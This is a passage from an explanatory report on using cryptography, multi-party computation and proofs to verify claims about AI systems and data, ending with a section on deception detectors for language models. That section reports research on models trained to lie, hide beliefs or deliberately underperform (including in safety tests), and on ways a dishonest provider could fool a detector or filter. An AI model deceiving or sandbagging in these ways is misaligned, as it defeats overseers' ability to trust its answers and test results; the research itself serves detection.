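Hospitals can also train a model together without pooling their records. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the weights, called an update. Updates can still reveal patients' data, so many systems use secure aggregation, a form of multi-party computation that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. However, this prevents the server from calculating Shapley values, because that requires models for many different groups of hospitals.

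*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) uses the few models that remain available. Everyone knows the model before and after a training round. Each hospital also knows its own update, so it can calculate the final model without that update and the starting model with only that update added.

The simplest score, leave-one-out, is how much worse the final model gets without a hospital's update. Fair-Private averages this with how much the update alone improves the starting model, then rescales the scores so they add up to the total gain. The table applies these scores, and another called Everybody-Else, to the earlier example, treating its figures as the gains from combining updates.

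| Score | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Fair-Private | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Everybody-Else | 0.1075 | 0.1075 | 0.105 | 0.32 |

Leave-one-out gives A and B almost no credit because each can replace the other. Fair-Private happens to match the Shapley values exactly in this example. In tests with nine participants on four image datasets, Fair-Private's ranking had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.94 with the ranking from an approximate Shapley value, compared with 0.55 to 0.82 for leave-one-out.

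Each hospital has to calculate and report both scores itself, and the server can't check them without seeing the hospital's update. Under Everybody-Else, each hospital instead reports what the others achieved. It compares the final model with the starting model plus its own update, and compares the starting model with the final model without its update. The server credits both differences equally to all the other hospitals. Everybody-Else ranked participants about as well as Fair-Private, but it pulls their scores closer together. In one of the researchers' examples, a participant that contributed nothing receives a quarter of the total.

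Everybody-Else doesn't remove the incentive to lie either. Because the scores are rescaled to a fixed total, a hospital that understates the others' achievements raises its own score. If A reported zero for both of its comparisons in the example, its share would rise from 34 to 50 per cent. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital could understate the others' achievements, and suggest looking for outliers or using medians. It might be better for each hospital to commit to its update and prove in zero knowledge that its reported figures follow from that update. The hospitals would also have to prove that the committed updates are the ones that went into the sum.

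### Changing the data between training runs

If participants calculate Shapley values by retraining, they must supply their data again for each group. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, show how a data owner can profit by supplying different data each time.

The attack works when the calculation treats blocks of data, not whole owners, as the participants. A good result from a group of blocks then raises an owner's score if the owner has more than its usual share of the blocks in that group, and lowers it if the owner has less. Suppose an owner holds 4 of 12 blocks. It wants a good model from a group with three of its blocks and one other, so it secretly supplies all four of its own. It wants a bad model from a group with one of its blocks and five others, so it corrupts its block. The attack doesn't change the final model, because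 the owners trained it before the valuation began.

In experiments with three owners, the attacker's Shapley value rose by 106 to 210 per cent, depending on how the data were divided, and the other owners lost the same amount. Zheng and colleagues propose a variant called Truth-Shapley, which first treats each owner's full dataset as one participant and then divides that owner's value among its blocks. Groups that contain only part of an owner's data no longer affect that owner's total, and the attack gained nothing. The guarantee assumes that owners believe their full, genuine data produce the best model. It also takes the list of owners as given, so it doesn't prevent anyone from joining under two names.

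Commitments also defend against this attack, because an owner would have to prove that every training run used the data it had committed to. ZK-VALUE prevents the attack with less computation, since each hospital submits its records once and nobody retrains a model. A hospital could still commit to invented records.

### How much of the work an AI did

In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic said its model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, a modification or a set of changes. The filing also doesn't disclose how much of the generated code went into use without people reworking it. The figure comes from internal records, and since Anthropic sells Claude as a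 programming tool, a high figure is also good advertising. An investor might reasonably ask for a proof.

1. A committed record of changes: Anthropic would publish a commitment to every change in its code as it happened, so that it couldn't rewrite the history later.
2. An inference proof for each change: this would show that committed Claude weights produced the text of the change.
3. An agreed unit of contribution: the statement has to specify what to count and how to treat code that a person edited.

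AI's measured share of a codebase can depend on the unit used. Suppose Claude makes nine changes of 10 lines each and an engineer makes one change of 910 lines. Claude made 90 per cent of the changes but wrote only 9 per cent of the lines. Thubron observes in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* that companies don't agree on a unit. Snap's figure of 65 per cent refers to new code, while Chime's 84 per cent refers to the code it shipped.

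A percentage also doesn't show how much people still do. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times its 2024 level. If Claude's 90 per cent share is measured in the same unit, the remaining tenth is more than 4.5 times what an engineer contributed in 2024. A 90 per cent share is therefore compatible with engineers writing more code than before, less, or about the same amount.

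Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that AI collaborated on more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research work in August 2026 but led only 26 per cent of it, up from 1 per cent in March. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already put Claude's share of the code at 90 per cent in October 2025, so that share barely moved while Claude's role in research changed a great deal.

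The main obstacles to a proof would be technical rather than financial. An auditor could draw 1,000 changes at random from the committed record, enough to estimate a share of 90 per cent to within about two percentage points. At 10,000 tokens per change, proving them would cost about $160 at Solberg's price for a model with 32 billion weights, and more for a larger model. But the available systems would handle long programming sessions poorly, and ordinary replies rarely match an integer model's output exactly. Anthropic probably couldn't prove its September figure afterwards. It would have to generate future code in a way it can prove, or let a trusted checker repeat the computation.

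Even with a complete set of valid proofs, the company could mislead the investor. It decides which changes go into the record, so it could leave out a project that people wrote by hand. It could also have Claude make thousands of trivial changes to raise Claude's share. To check that the record is complete, the auditor could require that the recorded changes, applied in order, produce exactly the software the company releases. This would expose missing changes to that software, but not to internal tools or abandoned projects.

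Human editing is harder to deal with. A proof could apply a mechanical rule, such as crediting Claude with every line that appears unchanged in one of its replies. But if Claude writes 200 lines that don't work and an engineer fixes them by changing one character, the rule gives Claude 99.5 per cent of the credit. The rule also gives no credit for the engineer's instructions, however detailed. An engineer could even write a program, paste it into the prompt and ask Claude to repeat it, and the inference proof would be valid because Claude did produce the text. In Mint's *90% of code at Anthropic now written by AI*, Amodei describes engineers as editing code, supervising groups of models and writing the hardest tenth themselves, and a line count gives little weight to any of this.

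An inference proof can't show that code without a proof came from a person. An engineer might have copied it from another company's model, or from a version of Claude outside the commitment. The engineer could also get another model's code credited to Claude by pasting it into a prompt and having Claude repeat it. At best, the proofs establish a minimum for how much text Claude produced. They can't establish a maximum for how much came from AI, so they can't help a writer or student prove that they worked without it.

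Applying the Shapley value to people and AI systems wouldn't avoid these choices. If a program needs both Claude and an engineer, each gets half the credit. If the company also lists the engineer's reviewer as essential, Claude's share falls to a third, even though Claude did the same work.

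## Measuring impact on private records by joint computation

An AI system's impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which a share of the code or the data doesn't measure. Suppose a company sells a system that identifies hospital patients who need extra care after discharge, and claims that it prevents readmissions. The company's logs show which patients staff used the system for, and the hospital's records show which patients were readmitted. The hospital can't disclose its patients' outcomes and the company won't disclose its logs, so neither can check the claim alone.

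The claim depends on true records, a correctly computed estimate, and assumptions about what caused the difference. Multi-party computation can ensure that the estimate is computed correctly. It helps with the records only if somebody signs them at their source. For example, if an insurer signs every bill for a hospital stay, the joint computation can check the signatures, so the hospital can't invent or alter a stay. The hospital could still leave out stays unless the insurer also signs the number of bills. Checking signatures also doesn't detect mistakes in the bills that the insurer signed.

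### What a correct estimate can show

Suppose staff used the system for 200 patients, of whom 48 came back, and didn't use it for another 200, of whom 60 came back. The readmission rates are 24 and 30 per cent, so the estimated impact is a reduction of 6 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such an estimate varies by chance, is

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 200 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 0.044,

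or 4.4 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a reduction of 14.7 points to an increase of 2.7. The data therefore fit a large benefit, no effect or slight harm, and a perfect computation doesn't change that. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 6 points, the study would need about 850 patients in each group. Joint computation can help with this, because more hospitals can take part if they don't have to pool their records.

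The comparison also assumes that the two groups were alike. Suppose 20 per cent of mild cases and 40 per cent of severe cases come back whether or not anyone uses the system. If staff used it for 160 mild and 40 severe cases, 32 + 16 = 48 would come back. If the other group had 100 mild and 100 severe cases, 20 + 40 = 60 would come back. The system would have had no impact, and the whole difference would come from how staff chose the patients.

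Assigning patients at random removes this bias, and cryptography can show that the assignment was random. The hospital commits to its list of patients, and a random number published afterwards decides who goes into which group. But cryptography can't show that staff followed the assignment. Nurses might also learn from the system's advice and take better care of the group treated without it, which would hide part of the benefit.

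### Multiplying numbers that nobody sees

Parties can add shared secrets without exchanging messages, but matching the company's logs with the hospital's outcomes requires multiplication, which does need messages. The usual method for multiplying, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses random helper values prepared in advance.

Suppose two parties hold shares of x = 7 and y = 5 and want shares of xy. They also hold shares of two random numbers, a = 3 and b = 4, and of their product, c = 12. Neither party knows any of these five numbers.

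1. The parties combine their shares of x − a and y − b, which reveals the differences 4 and 1.
2. Since x = a + 4 and y = b + 1, the product is c + 4b + 1a + 4 × 1, or 12 + 4 × 4 + 1 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 35.
3. Each party works out its part of this sum from its own shares. Modulo 101, say the first party's shares of a, b and c are 60, 90 and 33, and the second party's are 44, 15 and 80. The first party gets 33 + 4 × 90 + 60 + 4 = 457, which leaves 53. The second gets 80 + 4 × 15 + 44 = 184, which leaves 83. Only one of them adds the final 4.

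The results, 53 and 83, add up to 136, which is 35 modulo 101. The parties now hold shares of the product and can use them in further steps without revealing it.

The differences 4 and 1 reveal nothing about x and y as long as a and b are random and secret. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) explains why every secret needs a fresh random number. If the parties reused a = 3 for a secret 9, they would reveal the difference 6, and comparing it with the earlier 4 would show that the two secrets differ by 2. Whoever prepares the helper values also mustn't see the differences, because they could add 3 and 4 to get x.

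In the readmission study, let uᵢ be 1 if staff used the system for patient i and 0 otherwise, and let rᵢ be 1 if that patient was readmitted and 0 otherwise. The company secret-shares the u values and the hospital secret-shares the r values. The sum of all uᵢrᵢ is 48, the number of readmissions among patients for whom staff used the system. Subtracting this from the hospital's total of 108 gives 60 readmissions among the other patients. The computation takes only 400 multiplications, which can all run at the same time, and the parties reveal only the totals.

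### Two studies on real records

In 2015, Estonian statisticians used multi-party computation to link tax and education records. Universities suspected that many computing students failed to graduate because they took jobs, but tax secrecy law prevented the statisticians from seeing individual incomes. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how two state bodies and Cybernetica, the company that developed the software, held shares of about 10.5 million tax records and 623,361 education records. Estonia's data protection authority concluded that the study didn't process personal data and needed no permission.

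To group the records by person, the servers shuffled them and encrypted the identifiers inside the joint computation. They then revealed only the encrypted identifiers, which match when the originals do. This also reveals the size of each group, but the shuffling prevents anyone from linking a group to a person.

Preparing the data took 384 hours, compared with 60 hours for a larger artificial dataset on a local network. The servers also needed about 25 restarts, each of which could take up to a working day because three organisations had to coordinate.

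Because the analysts couldn't look at the data, mistakes wasted computing time and made some results unusable. One script counted most students as having no income, because it treated a person's total as missing if either of two sources was blank. Fixing this took two reruns and about two weeks of computing time. In another case, an analyst mixed up the codes for students who had graduated, quit or were still studying. The resulting graphs looked plausible, so nobody noticed until late in the study, and some were unusable in the final report. A proof of correct computation would have been valid for the wrong graphs too, since the servers ran the script as written.

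The study found that computing students didn't work more than others during their bachelor's degrees, which counts against the universities' explanation. However, it looked only for correlations. Even if students with jobs had dropped out more often, some might have taken jobs because they had already lost interest in their studies.

A wage survey in Boston has used a form of additive secret sharing for about a decade. According to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*, each company adds huge random numbers to its pay totals for men, women and other groups. It sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent organisation. The organisation gives the university only the sum of all the companies' random numbers, which the university subtracts from the sum of the disguised totals. If the university and the organisation colluded, they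 could recover every company's figures.

The latest survey covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations and found that the gap between men's and women's pay fell from 21 cents per dollar in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025 (Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026)). Part of the change came from a fall in men's pay, which the sociologist Neha Gondal said the data couldn't explain. Participation is voluntary and covers about 11 per cent of the area's employees, so the figures may also depend on which organisations take part. They can't be used to measure the effect of a particular equal-pay policy.

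### Outside research on recommender systems

The best-documented outside studies of AI systems use arrangements simpler than multi-party computation. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* describes audits of the recommendation algorithms at LinkedIn and Dailymotion. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops PySyft, software for analysing data that stay with their owner. LinkedIn allowed remote queries of about 70 million rows of data on what its recommender had shown, according to OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software.

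With PySyft, a researcher proposes a question and the data owner decides whether to approve it (*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025)). PySyft can incorporate multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs, but neither is necessary when one company already holds all the records. The researcher must trust that the company has provided the real records and left nothing out.

Logs of this kind record what people saw, but not what they would have done if the algorithm had shown them something else. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, on a related project, concludes that the best methods for studying effects on users are those companies use themselves, which outsiders can't run. A platform can give randomly chosen users a different version of its recommender and compare their behaviour with that of other users. Outsiders could design such an experiment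 and demand a proof that the result follows from committed logs, but the company would still have to run it. ZkAudit's counterfactual audit compares the recommendations of two models, not users' reactions, so it can't replace the experiment.

### What the published result gives away

Suppose the hospital and the company repeat their computation after adding one patient to the first group, and the number of readmissions rises from 48 to 49. The company now knows that this patient was readmitted, even though both computations kept every input secret.

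A traditional safeguard is to leave out small groups. The Estonian statisticians ran a parallel study that dropped students if fewer than three people shared their combination of characteristics. This removed 10 to 30 per cent of the sample, and the resulting estimates of how many students worked differed from the correct ones by 4 to 13 per cent. Applying the rule to the tax data as well would have removed 84 to 97 per cent.

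Differential privacy adds random noise to the result instead. Let M be the procedure that produces the noisy result, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.5, one patient's record can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely. An observer who starts out 50 per cent sure that a patient came back can therefore become at most 62 per cent sure, even knowing every other patient's outcome.

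For a count, adding noise from a Laplace distribution is enough. This distribution is symmetric around zero and makes large values exponentially unlikely. With ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 patients. Adding it to both counts in the readmission study raises the standard error from 4.4 to about 4.9 points. With 20,000 patients per group, the standard error would be 0.44 points, and the noise would add almost nothing to it.

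Repeated releases weaken the guarantee. Ten releases, each with ε = 0.5, have a combined ε of up to 5, and e⁵ is about 148, so the parties have to agree on a limit on the total in advance. They should also generate the noise jointly, because a party that knew the noise could subtract it. The auditors of LinkedIn and Dailymotion used differential privacy. Bogdanov and colleagues did not, although their software supported it, because they wanted to show how accurate their results could be.

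### Tests with secret weights and secret questions

An auditor has a similar problem when both the model and the test are secret. The auditor must keep the test questions secret to reuse them, and some, such as those about biological weapons, may be too dangerous to share. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect the auditor's secrets particularly poorly.

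Under multi-party computation, the developer would provide its weights and the auditor would provide its questions, both as private inputs. The parties could grade the answers inside the computation and reveal only the score.

In practice, auditors have used trusted hardware for this. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Google's model and the two institutes' unreleased questions were brought together only inside protected graphics chips. In an earlier pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, OpenMined tested the method on an openly available model in place of Anthropic's own (OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). NIST, the US standards agency, says its AI evaluation centre,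 CAISI, has also agreed to work with OpenMined on confidential tests.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a research meeting in May, describes current protected chips as generally unsuitable for large-scale use of the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

### The cost of running a language model on shares

Multi-party computation wouldn't require trust in a chip maker, but it is far slower. As with proofs, most of the time goes to functions such as softmax and the activation function, not to matrix products, which each need only one round of messages. These functions require comparisons, and neither party can tell from its share of a number whether that number is above or below zero.

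Some of the fastest systems handle comparisons with function secret sharing. Before the computation, a dealer gives each party a key that encodes the comparison for a random mask. The parties add this mask to the hidden number and reveal the sum. Each party then applies its key to the sum and gets a share of the answer. This takes few messages, but the keys are large and can be used only once.

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for private inference and projects the resources four of them would need to run larger models. The table gives the time per token.

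| System | Method | 7 to 13 billion weights, published | 70 billion, projected | 405 billion, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties and a dealer, without the time to prepare keys | 23 to 38 seconds | 115 seconds | 6.4 minutes |
| NEXUS | Homomorphic encryption, average over 32 requests | 52 seconds | 7.6 minutes | 44 minutes |
| PUMA | Three parties | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
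| BumbleBee | Two parties, with some homomorphic encryption | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |

These times aren't a fair ranking, because the systems ran on different hardware and made different security assumptions. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems had directly comparable published results. NEXUS also takes about 28 minutes per token for a single request, about 30 times its average in a batch.

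In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, SIGMA took about 22 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B with a prompt of 131 tokens. At that rate, 1,000 short multiple-choice questions would take about six hours, which is practical for an audit. If the model instead wrote 200 tokens per answer, the test would take 52 days.

For a model with 70 billion weights, the 1,000 multiple-choice answers would take about 32 hours of computing. But SIGMA would also need about 1.4 terabytes of fresh keys for each answer. Sending them over a fast local network would take 20 minutes per answer, or two weeks for the whole test. Ma and colleagues made the keys 20 to 24 per cent smaller and the computation 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast, which is only a modest improvement. They also treat the weights as public by default, and hiding them makes the matrix products more demanding.

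The largest conventional model in the review, from 2024, has 13 billion weights. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that most tests use models no larger than about the size of BERT, an early language model with at most a few hundred million weights. Secret tests of leading models will therefore probably depend on trusted hardware for some time.

Researchers also found SIGMA about 15 times as fast as zkLLM's proofs, but newer proof systems have made that comparison out of date. Sable proves about seven times as many tokens per second as SIGMA processes, for a model more than four times as large, although it runs on a different chip and doesn't hide the weights.

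### Parties that cheat

Most of these systems are secure only against semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. In the review by Das and colleagues, 55 of the 62 systems assumed semi-honest parties, and only four protected against malicious parties, which may send any message. The Estonian study also assumed semi-honest behaviour, backed by contracts that forbade the three organisations from colluding. That was reasonable for public bodies with little to gain from cheating, but a developer whose product might fail an audit has a strong motive to cheat.

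A common defence attaches a secret tag to every shared value. Suppose the parties hold shares of a random key, 8, that none of them knows. For the value 35, they also hold shares of the tag 8 × 35 = 280, which is 78 modulo 101. A party that changes its share to turn 35 into 36 must also raise the tag by 8. Because it doesn't know the key, it has to guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of success. A much larger modulus makes that chance negligible.

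*Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia et al., 2025) uses checks of this kind for three parties. It is up to 5.3 times as fast as earlier systems with malicious security, and on the small models BERT and GPT-2 its speed during the computation itself is similar to that of semi-honest systems. But it assumes at least two of the three parties are honest, and an audit with only a developer and an auditor has no honest majority if one of them cheats. *Shark* (Gupta, Chandran et al., 2025) addresses this case with function secret sharing, because the previous best protocol needed too much helper data and too many messages. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang et al., 2026) reports speeds up to 18.9 times those of earlier malicious-secure frameworks. Protection against cheating is therefore becoming more efficient, though mostly on models far smaller than those auditors want to test.

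Inference can also be checked statistically, with less computation. The customer adds one of 100 possible noise patterns to the hidden prompt, and a small trained program predicts the pattern from the output. A provider that skips part of the text has to guess the pattern for that part, with at most a 1 in 100 chance of being right. The check works under multi-party computation unless all the computing parties collude. But the program predicts the pattern correctly at only about 99 per cent of positions. If its errors were independent and the customer required a match at every position, an honest run over 100 tokens would fail 63 per cent of the time.

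### A proof for outsiders

Secret tags convince only the parties that hold shares of the key. If the hospital and the company want to convince an insurer, they need a proof that anyone can check.

A suitable type of commitment is almost enough to check a sum. The commitment to a number x is gˣhˢ modulo a large prime, where g and h are public numbers whose relation nobody knows, and s is random. Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers. The three hospitals counting patients with a rare disease could have published commitments to 20, 35 and 14, which anyone could multiply to get a commitment to 69. The hospitals would then reveal the total and the sum of their random numbers, and a false total of 79 would not match the combined commitment. The Boston survey could add the same safeguard.

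Products need an additional zero-knowledge proof that each one is correct. For the readmission study, a public procedure could look like this.

1. Before the study, the hospital and the company publish the analysis plan and the hospital commits to the list of patients. A public random number then assigns the patients to groups.
2. After the study, the company commits to its logs and the hospital to its outcomes, with the insurer's signatures.
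3. The parties check the signatures and compute the two counts jointly, with malicious security.
4. They jointly produce a proof that the published counts follow from the committed records and that they drew any noise as agreed.

With 400 patients, the statistics need only a few hundred multiplications, compared with billions for a single token from a language model. Checking the signatures would take most of the computation, and even that is small by comparison. The parties can therefore use much stronger protection for an impact estimate than for a private test of a large model. If they leave the computation to outside servers, they can use a method like the one in *Homomorphic Secret Sharing with Verifiable Evaluation* (Choudhuri, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which guarantees a correct result even when the servers are malicious. The data stay secret as long as at least one server is honest.

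Without the analysis plan, the parties could compare many outcomes and publish only the most flattering one, and its proof would still be valid. A developer could similarly submit many versions of a model to the same test.

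## What can be proved about honesty

When a developer tells a regulator that its AI system is honest, the claim could be about the company that runs the system, the reported test results, or the model itself.

- Provider honesty: the provider tells the truth about which model, hidden instructions and settings it uses.
- Developer honesty: the developer tells the truth about how the model did in tests.
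- Model honesty: the model doesn't assert anything that it represents internally as false.

Provider honesty and developer honesty can both be stated as claims about computations, so proofs can support both. An inference proof shows that a committed model produced a reply, and Song's commitment also covers the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens. But if a second model summarises the hidden reasoning for the customer, the provider has to commit to that model separately. For test results, the developer commits to the model before the auditor reveals the questions, and then proves the score.

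Model honesty has no agreed formal definition to turn into a circuit, so a proof can only verify claims about a proxy measure, such as a test score or the output of a lie detector.

### What counts as a lie

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of lying, in which a model lies if it makes a false statement that it believes to be false. "Belief" here means whatever the model represents as true. Suppose a developer trains a model to say that the sky is green. The model lies only if it still represents the sky as blue. The training may instead have changed what it represents as true, or taught it to produce the sentence by rote.

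Role-play makes it harder to define a lie. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, told three models to act as characters such as a flat-earther and asked them whether the Earth is a round globe. They count a false answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says in its ordinary role as an assistant. Cooney and colleagues point out that role-play may lead a model to sincerely adopt the character's belief, in which case the same answer isn't a lie under their definition. The designers of a proof system would have to choose a definition before they could prove whether such an answer was a lie.

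Either definition also requires a way to find out what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues trained models to treat every user as a woman, or every user as a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. One model chose feminine forms when a user asked it to translate a sentence into French, but said it had no information when the user asked about their gender directly. On a set of such indirect questions, models built on two Qwen models acted on the trained gender in 60 and 78 per cent of cases. That is fairly good evidence of a hidden belief, but the researchers could collect it only because they knew what to look for. They also surveyed seven families of models that other teams had trained to deceive. For most families, they found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

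Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity here. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it states is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test sets only from lies that someone can detect in some setting.

If honesty had a formal definition, the cryptography would be manageable in principle. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) describes how the owner of a hidden system can prove that the system satisfies a formula about its behaviour over time. For lift-control software, the formula might require that the lift never moves while its doors are open. A formula for honesty would need a term for what the model represents as true, and nobody has an accepted way to calculate it.

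### A score on an honesty test

An auditor can avoid the question of what a model believes by comparing its answers in different situations. Cooney and colleagues built a set of about 5,000 examples from trivia questions. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under neutral instructions, which they took as evidence that it knew the answer. They then asked again with instructions that encouraged honesty or lying, for example by pressuring the model. They use the set to evaluate lie detectors, but an auditor could adapt it to measure how often pressure makes a model contradict the answer it gave under neutral instructions.

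That score is an ordinary computation that takes two runs per question and compares two short answers. With 5,000 questions and 200 tokens per run, the proof would cover two million tokens and cost about $32 at Solberg's price. Liang and colleagues' design allows for scores of this general kind, although they haven't timed a complete proof. Among the stand-ins for honesty, a test score is the closest to practical use on large models.

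The score detects only the contradictions that the auditor thinks to look for. Another of Cooney and colleagues' models deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English but answers normally in other languages. An auditor who asked every question in English would see a model that was consistently poor at mathematics, and would detect the deception only by repeating some questions in another language.

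### A deception detector inside the proof

A lie detector that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token, might find deception that the text doesn't reveal. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each of a token's activations at a chosen layer by a fixed weight and adds up the products to get a score. If the average score over the reply exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the reply.

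An inference proof already commits to the activations, so adding a deception probe would take very little extra work. For Qwen2.5-32B, the probe takes 5,120 multiplications per token, compared with about 33 billion for running the model. None of the systems described so far includes such a probe.

The nearest thing that researchers have built is a detector for a different fault. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, check whether an answer is faithful to the documents that the software retrieved for the model. Their detector averages the activations over the main words of the answer to get a row a, represents the documents by a second row d, and calculates the distance

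D = √((a − d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − d)).

The matrix Σ describes how much the values usually vary in each direction, so an unusual difference counts for more. If one value typically varies by 1 and another by 0.1, a gap of 0.5 counts as 0.5 in the first value and as 5 in the second. On biomedical questions, an unfaithful answer had a 94 per cent chance of having a greater distance than a faithful one.

Making the proof takes only about 12 milliseconds because the circuit contains the distance calculation but not the model's run. Nothing therefore ties the row a to the answer, and a dishonest provider could submit a copy of d in place of a and prove a distance of zero. Preventing this would require an inference proof, which takes much more work, and an answer that faithfully repeats a false document would still pass.

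Rounding can also damage a detector. Yu and colleagues' detector kept 99.8 per cent of its performance when they stored fractions to 16 binary digits, but only 82.4 per cent with 8. Anyone who puts a probe into a proof would have to test the probe on the integer model.

It is also unclear who would train the probe. Cooney and colleagues trained a separate one for every model, and an auditor without the weights can't do that. The auditor could instead send example texts, some honest and some deceptive, after the developer has committed to the weights, so that the developer has no chance to train the model against them. The developer would then prove the model's activations for each text. The average for the deceptive texts minus the average for the honest ones can serve as the probe's weights, and calculating it takes little more than addition.

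Trusted hardware can already show that a public filter ran on a reply. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a system for AI agents whose instructions are kept secret by their developers, and describe it in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. Generating replies and running the filters took 25 to 38 per cent longer on the trusted hardware than on an ordinary machine. One filter, which checked facts by searching the web, caught 81 per cent of false answers, but 29 per cent of the answers it flagged were true. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the hardware's attestation as a proof of safety, partly because a dishonest developer can study the public filter and look for deceptive replies that pass.

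### How well the detectors work

The best-known results on deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B and, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), tested them on cases where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed in safety tests. They reported catching at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies, with false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code, which set the threshold from individual tokens instead of each reply's average. Correcting this lowered the detection rate to 73.2 per cent.

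Probes seem to detect deception well only in fairly capable models. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, reached 70 to 80 per cent accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and exceeded 90 per cent on versions trained to reason. It also found 20 to nearly 100 separate directions in the activations that indicate deception, so there may be no single "lying signal" for a proof to test.

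Most of this evidence comes from models instructed to lie. Cooney and colleagues compared instructed lying with lying that a model had learned in training. The table gives median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies that pass, so guessing gives 0.5. Separation is the chance that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest reply.

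| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Separation, instructed lies | Separation, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, reached 0.82 on trained lies. That figure probably overstates how well it works, because the researchers had chosen examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but might still be useful as part of a wider audit.

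Von Klinski and colleagues investigated why probes fail. In one test, they asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. A probe that had learned to recognise disobedience would flag the correct answer. Two other tests separated truth from likely wording and from a character's beliefs. Eight earlier probes each failed at least one of the three tests. The researchers' new probe, trained partly on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three, so better training data may fix some of these faults.

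When lies are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged replies are honest. Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches 95 per cent of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Out of a million replies, the detector flags 950 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones. Only 8.7 per cent of the 10,940 flagged replies are deceptive. Of the 989,060 replies that pass, 50 are deceptive, or 0.005 per cent.

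A proof that a reply passed this detector would therefore be useful, since it lowers the chance of deception from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. A flag is weak evidence of a lie, and somebody would have to investigate nearly 11,000 flagged replies to find the 950 deceptive ones.

The results are worse with a weaker detector. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification by AI agents with a separation of 0.979. Despite this high score, the probe caught only 56.8 per cent of deceptive runs with false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, and 18.9 per cent with false alarms on 1 per cent. If the last pair of rates applied to single replies, of which 0.1 per cent were deceptive, fewer than 2 per cent of flagged replies would be deceptive. A pass would lower the chance of deception only from 0.1 to 0.08 per cent, so proving that a reply passed would have little value.

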